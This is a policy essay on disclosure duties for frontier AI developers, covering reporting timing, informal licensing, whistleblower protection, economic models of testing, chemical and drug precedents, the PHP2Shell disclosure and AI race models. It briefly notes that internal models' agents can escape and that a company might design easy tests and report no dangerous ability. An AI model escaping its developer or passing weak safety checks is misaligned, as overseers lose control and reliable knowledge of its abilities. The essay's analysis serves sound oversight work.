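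Incidents are a convenient trigger for reporting because they usually have a date and often a victim who notices. Hugging Face, for example, announced the breach before OpenAI did. But outsiders rarely see a capability appear, and even the developer may miss it at first, as in the AES episode. A rule on capabilities therefore needs a threshold for what counts, and it covers only capabilities the company has tested for.

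Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report what would most change officials' understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected results, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think the rule can be this broad as long as each report is short. The encryption findings would almost certainly qualify, but a company might struggle to decide which of its many surprising results to send, which is partly why Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the rules. New York's new office will have some of that power, and could perhaps use it to request capability reports without a new law.

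The timing of reports is also disputed. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new model, meaning when it makes the model available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger this duty, even though thieves can steal it and its agents can escape. Arnold and Llerena say evaluators such as METR are also concerned that linking safety reports to release encourages companies to rush assessments before a launch.

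Regular reporting avoids these problems, but it isn't always faster. Under a three-month schedule, a company that starts using a model on a random date waits about 45 days on average for its next report. Anthropic took about that long to announce Mythos Preview, so officials would have learned of it at about the same time either way. The schedule makes a bigger difference when a model stays private for longer, as GPT-4 did for seven months. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing internal models' benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

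One advantage of using release as the trigger for reporting is that everyone can see it. A regulator can check whether a report accompanied a new product, but can't easily tell when employees started using a model or whether a quarterly summary left a model out.

### Does the US license AI models in practice?

On June 12, ten days after Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic responded to the controls by withdrawing both models for everyone until July 1.

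OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it introduced the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the restriction. Altman called the restriction "bad news." Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it, without explicit authority from Congress. The export controls on Anthropic also showed other companies what could happen if they refused a "voluntary" request. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court, and Conner thinks secret rules make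 it easy to punish opponents and reward allies.

Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but the argument has supporters on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order an involuntary preapproval system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without clear rules.

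"Licensing" is a fair description of June and July, when one company lost permission to offer its models and another waited for approval, though a normal licensing system would also include published criteria and a way to appeal. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

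This informal power gives companies a reason to tell officials about dangerous capabilities even where no law requires it, because a company that expects to need approval for its next model won't want to surprise the government. That may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI reported the encryption weaknesses, though they may also have done so out of concern for the public. The pressure would be much weaker on a company that planned to keep a model for its own use.

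### Protection for employees who speak up

In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," criticizing AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly cited the letter when legislators were considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed later that year. The bill's successor, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers.

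Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not prevent these employees from reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague able to investigate, or punish them for doing so. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

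Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee's retaliation case reaches court, the employee must show that reporting the danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

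But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a dangerous result has only California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking and so is little help if the company's silence is legal.

The list of permitted recipients is also short, and it doesn't include journalists, foreign governments or outside evaluators. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October are in a dispute with the company that is partly about contact with METR. Because METR is a private nonprofit, SB 53's new protections would not cover disclosures to it, even if the researchers were otherwise eligible. Other laws or their contracts might still protect them.

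Whistleblower protection elsewhere is uneven. The Illinois law includes it, but only from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's law lacks it, which Davis Polk lists among the main differences from California's law. In the EU, general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

An employee who wanted to reveal an encryption weakness would face further obstacles even in California. SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk might not cover the finding, and it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company and the NSA agreed by contract to keep a discovery secret, an employee would need a lawyer's advice before relying on the state's protection.

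## Would a duty to disclose discourage companies from testing?

Under California's duty to report assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a company that assesses less has less to report. Economists have long raised the objection that mandatory disclosure in general may lead companies to avoid looking for bad news they would have to reveal, leaving the public without the news or the research.

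### Three economic models

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) put the objection as a paradox: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Their model treats testing as free. Without a duty, a silent seller can't prove that it never tested, so buyers assume it is hiding something bad. The seller therefore does better to test and publish, through the same unraveling that Milgrom described. Under a duty, buyers can infer that a silent, law-abiding seller has no results, so they treat its product as average. A seller that prefers this can choose not to test.

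The paradox arises only if buyers are very suspicious of sellers who say nothing, and in laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, many people weren't suspicious enough. If buyers are more trusting, a seller with no duty to disclose may test, find something bad and get away with saying nothing.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that lets people raise a thing's value from information that only helps them predict it. A homeowner who discovers a leaking roof can repair it before it ruins the house, but one who discovers that the street will soon be noisy can only sell before the buyers find out. Shavell concludes that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, since some of the profit comes at the other party's expense. In Shavell's model, sellers should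 therefore have to disclose what they learn. Buyers may need to be allowed to keep quiet, because a prospector who had to announce a promising oil survey before buying the land would have little reason to pay for the survey.

A developer testing its own model is in the seller's position, which favors a duty to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* points out that owners often know more than buyers even before investigating. When they do, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure does better under some conditions. AI developers have this kind of prior knowledge because they watch a model train before they formally test it.

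*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares the two rules most fully. Polinsky and Shavell imagine many companies, each selling a different product that may harm its buyers. No company knows how harmful its product is until it pays for research, which costs some companies more than others. Buyers know the general spread of risks but can't tell which companies have done the research.

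Companies in this model do more research when they may stay silent, for two reasons. A company that finds bad news can pass for one that did no research, and a company that did no research loses sales because buyers suspect it of hiding something. But the companies that do this extra research publish only favorable results. Society learns some good news that nobody would otherwise have discovered, but misses the bad news that a duty to disclose would have revealed. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they could find no simple way to tell which one will be.

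Companies still do some research under a duty to disclose, because knowing a product's risk helps them set a better price. But if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the research is worth only half as much to the company as to society, so companies will skip some research that is worth doing.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. The first is that the state can, at least sometimes, discover what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell think this is reasonable because the state can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. The second is that the people harmed are customers. If a company must compensate them for all harm, however careful it was, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, since customers who expect full compensation don't need a warning. That result can't be relied on in an AI disaster, because most of the victims might never have bought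 anything from the company and the damage might exceed everything it owns.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to sell an AI model that has a 20% chance of containing a serious danger. A $2 million test would show for certain whether it does. Customers will pay $100 million in total for a model they know is safe and $50 million for one they know is dangerous. If they believe nobody has tested it, they will pay the weighted average, $90 million.

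| Rule | Company expects if it tests | Company expects if it doesn't | Its choice | What customers learn if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, trusting customers | $96 million | $90 million | Test, and hide a bad result | Nothing |
| No duty, suspicious customers | $88 million | $50 million | Test | They infer the danger from the silence |
| Duty to disclose | $88 million | $90 million | Don't test | Nothing |
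| Duty to test and disclose | $88 million | Not allowed | Test | The company tells them |

If customers are trusting, they assume that a silent company hasn't tested, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and still get $90 million. Suspicious customers know that the test is cheap, so they assume that a silent company got a bad result and pay only $50 million. Under a duty to disclose, testing brings the company no gain on average, so even a $2 million test isn't worth the cost.

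A company has more reason to test if it can use the result. Suppose it could remove the danger for $10 million and then sell the model for the full $100 million. Testing would bring in $96 million on average after all costs, so the company would test even under a duty to disclose. The duty discourages testing mainly when the company can't profitably act on a bad result.

The example also assumes that the company obeys the law. If customers believe it never tested, hiding a bad result is worth $40 million. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to make disclosure more profitable, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

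### Chemicals: reporting without testing

American chemical companies have worked under a duty to disclose since 1977. Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The evidence need not be conclusive. For example, under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company should report a significant increase in tumors in an animal study without first weighing it against other evidence.

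The original law did not generally require companies to test new chemicals before EPA reviewed them, although companies had to hand over any test data they already had. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, companies generally did no such testing. EPA estimated the toxicity of most new chemicals by comparing them with similar molecules. It could order tests on older chemicals, but only after making findings about risk or exposure that were hard to make without data. By 2005 it had ordered tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began.

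This fits the objection but doesn't prove it. Toxicity tests are expensive, and companies might have skipped them even if they could have kept the results secret. GAO did not compare these companies with similar ones that had no duty to report. In 2016, Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests.

The duty did lead companies to disclose some important research. In *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA officials, Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016) count more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, or roughly 500 a year. In the late 1990s, EPA learned from such reports about PFOS, a stain-repellent chemical that had spread through people and wildlife worldwide. The American manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and EPA restricted about 270 related chemicals.

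Companies had also left a great deal of research unreported. By 1991 some were complaining that EPA's penalties for late reports were high enough to discourage them from searching their old files. EPA responded with a one-time amnesty, under which a company that audited its files would pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million. Several companies paid the full $1 million, so each must have turned in at least 67 studies, even if all were charged at the higher rate. These companies had kept doing research despite the duty to report it, but had not reported what they found, whether through misunderstanding or concealment.

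### DuPont and the price of silence

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. Later in the decade it found PFOA in local drinking water at levels above its own guideline. DuPont later took part in the amnesty without handing over the 1981 study. According to EPA's memo on the eventual settlement, the agency learned of the 1981 results in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, sent it the documents.

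The maximum penalty for withholding that one study was $183.8 million. In 2005 DuPont settled all eight charges, without admitting liability, for a $10.25 million fine and $6.25 million of environmental projects (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*). EPA accepted so little partly because it feared losing in court. No judge had ever imposed the daily maximum for this offense, and DuPont could argue that the five-year time limit had passed. EPA's amnesty also weakened its case on drinking water. The agency had issued so many notices, waivers and amendments that the judge reported "great difficulty making sense" of them.

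Even so, the fine was more than ten times the previous record for this kind of violation. EPA says that companies sent in significantly more information after it filed the first complaint in 2004. The memo gives no figures and was written to defend the settlement, but the claim is plausible. The fine seems to have had less effect on DuPont itself, which later paid another penalty for withholding information about chemical risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

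The DuPont case supports disclosure duties more than it supports the economists' objection. The company wanted to know what PFOA did to its workers, and it kept studying the question for years under a legal duty to report. Enforcement failed because EPA had no way of knowing that the study existed until someone else found it.

### Medicines: compulsory tests, missing results

Drug companies can't avoid bad news by not testing, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't approve a new drug without trials. But for a long time they could choose which trials doctors heard about. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published.

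The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which were negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative results. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. The FDA had the full record throughout, so reporting results to a regulator did little to inform the doctors who prescribed the drugs.

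In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them publicly and post the results, generally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had posted results by the deadline, and 64% had posted them at all. Companies complied more often than universities. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to comply but had not yet fined any.

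Neither study measured whether the duty reduced research. The duty is very unlikely to have discouraged trials that a company needs for approval. It might discourage optional studies of drugs already on sale, because the results could hurt sales and the company may have little to gain from them.

Registration's great advantage over reporting alone is that sponsors register a trial before they know its result. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because a public list showed which trials had taken place, but nobody could have made such a count of DuPont's studies.

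### Oil and social media: research without a duty

Exxon had no legal duty to publish its climate research, and the research was very good. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviews all the known warming projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.2°C per decade. The scientists published some of this work in journals, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

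An oil company planning decades ahead had good reason to want accurate forecasts. A duty to publish them might have made it more cautious about commissioning them, or might simply have informed the public sooner. We can't tell which from this case, because no comparable oil company had such a duty.

More direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from Meta, although a leak, not a law, caused it. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after the leak, company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta called this a false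 narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a count of approved studies doesn't show which questions researchers learned to avoid. The leak also penalized Meta for doing the research, since a competitor that had never studied teenage girls had nothing to leak. A disclosure law would do the same if it applied only to companies that choose to investigate.

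### Making companies test

Polinsky and Shavell observe that the objection would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. In practice, regulators have to specify what companies must test, and these requirements are often narrow. They give the example of US bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

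*Test Design*, a theoretical study of sellers who choose their own tests, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate the market, and that a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI company that is required to test its model but free to design the test could similarly choose an easy one and report that the model showed no dangerous ability. As the AES episode suggests, the company might even believe its own report.

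Compulsory tests also accomplish little if the recipient does nothing with the results. GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* (1991) reports that EPA evaluated industry data on 13 chemicals and found that three were harmful. One of them, used mainly to make nylon, caused birth defects and affected an estimated 839,000 workers. EPA had not taken regulatory action on any of the three.

### Confidential reports

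A company has less to fear from a report that its customers won't see. In the worked example, suppose the company must report a bad result to a regulator, which makes the danger public in half of such cases. If customers draw no conclusion from the company's silence the rest of the time, testing brings in $92 million on average, compared with $90 million for not testing. The company therefore tests, and the regulator always learns the truth. But customers are not told about half of the dangerous models.

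The chemical law shows how common confidentiality claims can become. EPA officials told GAO that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. EPA could reject unjustified claims but lacked the staff to challenge many of them. It generally could not share confidential material even with state officials, some of whom wanted it to plan emergency responses to accidents at chemical plants.

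A workable rule would have to limit what companies can keep confidential. A company could reasonably withhold the method behind a dangerous AI capability, but it has a much weaker case for withholding the fact that the capability exists.

### Immunity for early reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

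The Federal Aviation Administration responded in 1975 with a program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid the penalty if the violation involved no crime or accident and the pilot has no other recent violation. The program has since collected more than two million reports.

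Aviation reporting is good evidence that protection makes people report. It is weaker evidence that protection makes them investigate, because a pilot who descends too early usually knows it without running a test. Environmental audits are a closer parallel, since a company has to decide to search for its own violations. Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its facilities after EPA capped the company's total liability for the audit at $600,000. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* records that the company turned in nine substantial-risk reports, each of which could otherwise have led to a million-dollar case.

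Some of this reporting would probably have happened anyway. When EPA surveyed companies that had used its later audit policy, several said they would have disclosed their violations without it because company policy required them to. One said it would not have, citing "No protection from fines." Companies look better if they say they would have disclosed anyway, so the survey may understate how much immunity matters. States evidently thought it mattered, since GAO found in 1998 that nine of the ten states it studied offered confidentiality or lower penalties for self-audits.

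The DuPont case is an example of a badly designed amnesty. An amnesty needs a clear scope and a firm end date, or companies will later argue that it excused everything. It should protect only companies that report before someone else exposes them, and it should leave victims free to sue for the harm itself.

AI companies face lawsuits like California's against OpenAI, so how courts treat their reports may matter more to them than relief from fines. If a company reports promptly, a law could bar courts from admitting the report as evidence against it, while still letting the state prove its case with other evidence.

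### Would AI developers test less?

A frontier developer would still test most of the abilities it hopes to sell. It needs to know how well a model writes code, and a model that is good at coding may well be good at hacking. It also needs to know which safeguards to build before release. In the worked example's terms, the company can use the result, so a duty to disclose it shouldn't discourage the company from testing.

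A duty to disclose is more likely to affect how thoroughly a company tests than whether it tests at all. Thorough testing of an AI model is expensive, and a company that must report dangerous abilities can stop after a few cheap tests without breaking any rule. Regulators could reduce this temptation by requiring companies to report their testing effort as well as their findings, as CIRG has already asked companies to do for attacks on encryption. They could also borrow registration from medicine, so that a company would tell the regulator which tests it planned before running them and then account for any missing results.

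AI regulators would have some advantages over EPA. There are only a few frontier developers, whereas thousands of companies make chemicals, and computers can automatically record when a test ran and what it produced. An inspector with access to those records would have a better chance of finding out what the company knew than EPA had with DuPont's paper files. A company could still hide a result by deleting the records or running the test under another name, so the penalty for hiding a result would have to be much larger than the penalty for reporting one late.

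A duty to disclose is most likely to discourage research that has no commercial use. A study of AI's effect on jobs, for example, may bring a developer only criticism, so a duty to publish it could deter the developer from starting it. Such research would then need public funding or independent researchers.

Searching for weaknesses in encryption already in use is different, because less of it isn't necessarily worse. In the earlier example of a hidden weakness, the worst result came when a company found the weakness and told nobody who could fix it. If a duty to tell those people made a company abandon a search it would otherwise have kept secret, everyone who relied on the encryption would be safer.

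## When does publishing a finding do more harm than good?

A developer can tell the people able to fix a weakness without telling everyone else. Publishing the finding reaches far more people, including attackers who may use it. Rival developers may also learn how close they are to the leader, and cut back on safety work to catch up or stay ahead.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false alarms, although they can do harm too.

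The obvious example is the details of a weapon, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. But a general idea can be dangerous without the details, because a capable developer can work those out. After the first nuclear explosion, every government knew a bomb was possible. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone draws attention to a fact that is already public. Attackers have many options and little idea which will work, so a list of what defenders fear most saves them a lot of searching.

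Publishing the method behind a code-breaking attack creates a data hazard. Even just announcing that an attack exists can create an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who catches someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller. OpenAI's order to avoid cryptography-breaking mathematics had a similar effect once the press reported it, since companies don't usually forbid research they expect to fail.

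### Who gains more from publication?

Bostrom catalogued these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of openness. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered both in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that how much publication helps attackers depends on how much they would have learned anyway and whether they have the skill to use the finding. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can spread. Software security usually meets both conditions for defenders, because a maker can write one patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their own field, where, for example, nobody can send the public a patch against a model that is good at deceiving people.

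The best data on the effects of publication come from software flaws. Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) used records of attacks to compare secret, published and patched flaws. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until someone published the flaws. When a maker patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then declined, probably because attackers can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they crept up again later.

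Publication also puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw. In a later study, Arora and other colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Publishing a flaw therefore tends to lead to both more attacks and a faster patch.

These studies cover a period when people wrote attacks by hand. AI models can now produce an attack on a newly disclosed flaw very quickly. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, this is why companies tried to keep two serious flaws secret that year until patches were ready.

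### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious of the two flaws back to 2024. A developer fixing another problem noticed that if a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP might leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but found no way to do it. Every repair they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking third-party add-ons, and the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

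Publishing the suspicion in 2024 might well have sped up the repair, if Arora's later result is any guide. It would also have pointed attackers to a flaw that had no fix.

On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack on PHP, using a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Its researchers were auditing PHP under an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported more ways to exploit it on August 24. Over the next ten weeks, PHP's maintainers wrote patches and arranged for the largest web hosts to get them before the public.

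The flaws stayed secret until October 20, two days before the planned release, when their reference numbers began circulating online. The maintainers then announced that patches were coming and moved the release forward by a day. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes what followed. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif mistakenly posted a video demonstrating the attack. The next morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in confidence, published it more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by saying that attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation replied that its team had found no working exploit in public.

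Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to October 17, four days before the patches came out. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Attempts multiplied once the patches were public, but few succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 22 that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by October 26 a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. On October 29, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation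 emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported at least six successful attacks. The security company Dream also alleged that a Chinese group had used the flaws to breach servers affiliated with the US government. Nobody had reported mass exploitation.

Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, with some luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. We can't know what would have happened under another plan, but publishing the method in August would have left most of the web exposed for ten weeks without a patch. Waiting much past October would also have been dangerous, because some attackers already knew enough to start trying.

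The danger continued after the release. Many servers still lacked the patches at the end of October. On November 19, Arghire (2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. One of these flaws existed because the original repair was incomplete.

### When the fix takes years

PHP users could install a patch on the day they heard of the flaw, but people who rely on a weak encryption method may have to wait years for every program, device and website they use to replace it.

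A publication timetable that suits a software flaw would be reckless for a flaw in widely used encryption, which takes much longer to replace. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose owners fix half of the remaining systems with a software flaw each week. Four weeks after publication, about 6% are still open to attack. If replacing the encryption in half of the affected systems takes three years, about 98% are still open after the same four weeks.

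Publication does less harm when operators can switch algorithms quickly, and systems can be built to make switching faster. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) argues that operators should be able to change algorithms without rebuilding everything around them. Ben-Sasson has a commercial interest in the use of varied algorithms, because he runs a company whose technology relies on hash functions, a rival to lattices. But CIRG, which has no such product, gave the same advice.

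A secret that must last for years is also more likely to get out than one that must last ten weeks, and even the PHP secret didn't quite last that long. But an attack on encryption is easier to keep secret in one respect, because many thousands of organizations can switch to post-quantum encryption while very few people know the attack. Distributors couldn't prepare the PHP patches without receiving the repaired code, and anyone who can read that code can work out the flaw.

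### A race between two teams

Publishing a finding can make rival developers less careful even if the finding is useless to criminals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of ending in disaster for everyone.

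A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and abilities that could be anything up to 2. One has an ability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If each knows only its own ability, each does best by setting safety at half that ability. The stronger team chooses 0.75, scores 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

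Now suppose both abilities become public. The weaker team sees that it could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.45. The stronger team expects this and cuts its own safety too. The cuts stop when the stronger team reaches a safety of 0.3 and a score of 1.2, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. The weaker team could match that score only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gains nothing by cutting further.

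If the weaker team's ability is only 0.4, however, the stronger team can take every precaution and still score 0.5, which its rival can't reach. In this case, making abilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 25% to zero.

Publishing therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The table shows the average chance of disaster across all possible pairs of abilities, calculated with the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

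| Enmity (*e*) | Highest possible ability | Teams know no abilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case where no team knows even its own ability, because no one could tell how hard the problem was. A developer that tests its models today knows much more about its own ability, so its choice is between the last two columns. Secrecy is safer in the first two rows, but publication is safer in the last, where ability matters less and cutting corners matters more. There, a team that can't see its rival's progress cuts many corners in case the rival is close, while publication lets a clear leader cut fewer.

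The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, although customers pay for reliable AI systems too. In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin, and the loser gets no second chance. Real AI companies have so far been able to lose one round and come back with a better system in the next. Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which leaves out accidents at the laboratory in second place.

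### When luck decides the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the best score always wins. In their version two countries race to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better performance is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness, written *m*. If the countries' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

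1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.5, the stronger country wins 73% of the time if *m* is 2 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 10. At the highest values of *m* the race works like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when countries' abilities are public than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a country's chances only slightly, so learning that a rival is close does less damage, while learning that a rival is distant still makes the race safer. They also found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster.

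It is hard to say which version fits AI better. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when builders must search through many ideas to find one that works. New AI models are mostly improved versions of old ones, which suggests that publishing findings about their abilities could be dangerous. But so far, a company with a slightly better model doesn't win the whole contest, which suggests the opposite. These models of the race can't show whether a particular announcement would speed it up, but they do suggest that a developer should worry most when a rival is close behind, a small lead matters a lot, and the two sides are hostile.

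### Rumors and imagined rivals

The argument for keeping abilities secret also depends on a team without information making a sensible guess. In both models, each side knows the true range of abilities its rival might have. A real developer may have only rumors, which can be exaggerated.

The atomic bomb is the best-known example. During the Second World War, American officials didn't know how far Germany had got and feared losing the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, privately urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing to promote the American one if he had known Germany would fail.

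However, better information might not have stopped the Manhattan Project. By late 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from building a bomb, but work on the American bomb continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed. News that a rival is far behind is most likely to slow a race if it arrives early, before the project has acquired other purposes.

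AI developers and governments could make the same mistake about one another. Foreign intelligence services could see the encryption rumors of November 2026. If they concluded that an American company could already read encrypted messages, they would have had a strong reason to speed up their own programs. Anthropic's publication of the lattice results, together with CIRG's cost estimate, gave them a more modest picture of the capability.

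Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down. In their model, such agreements would help regardless of what the teams knew, because less enmity always reduces risk.

### Telling of a danger and telling how

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each level of disclosure helps attackers and affects rivals differently.

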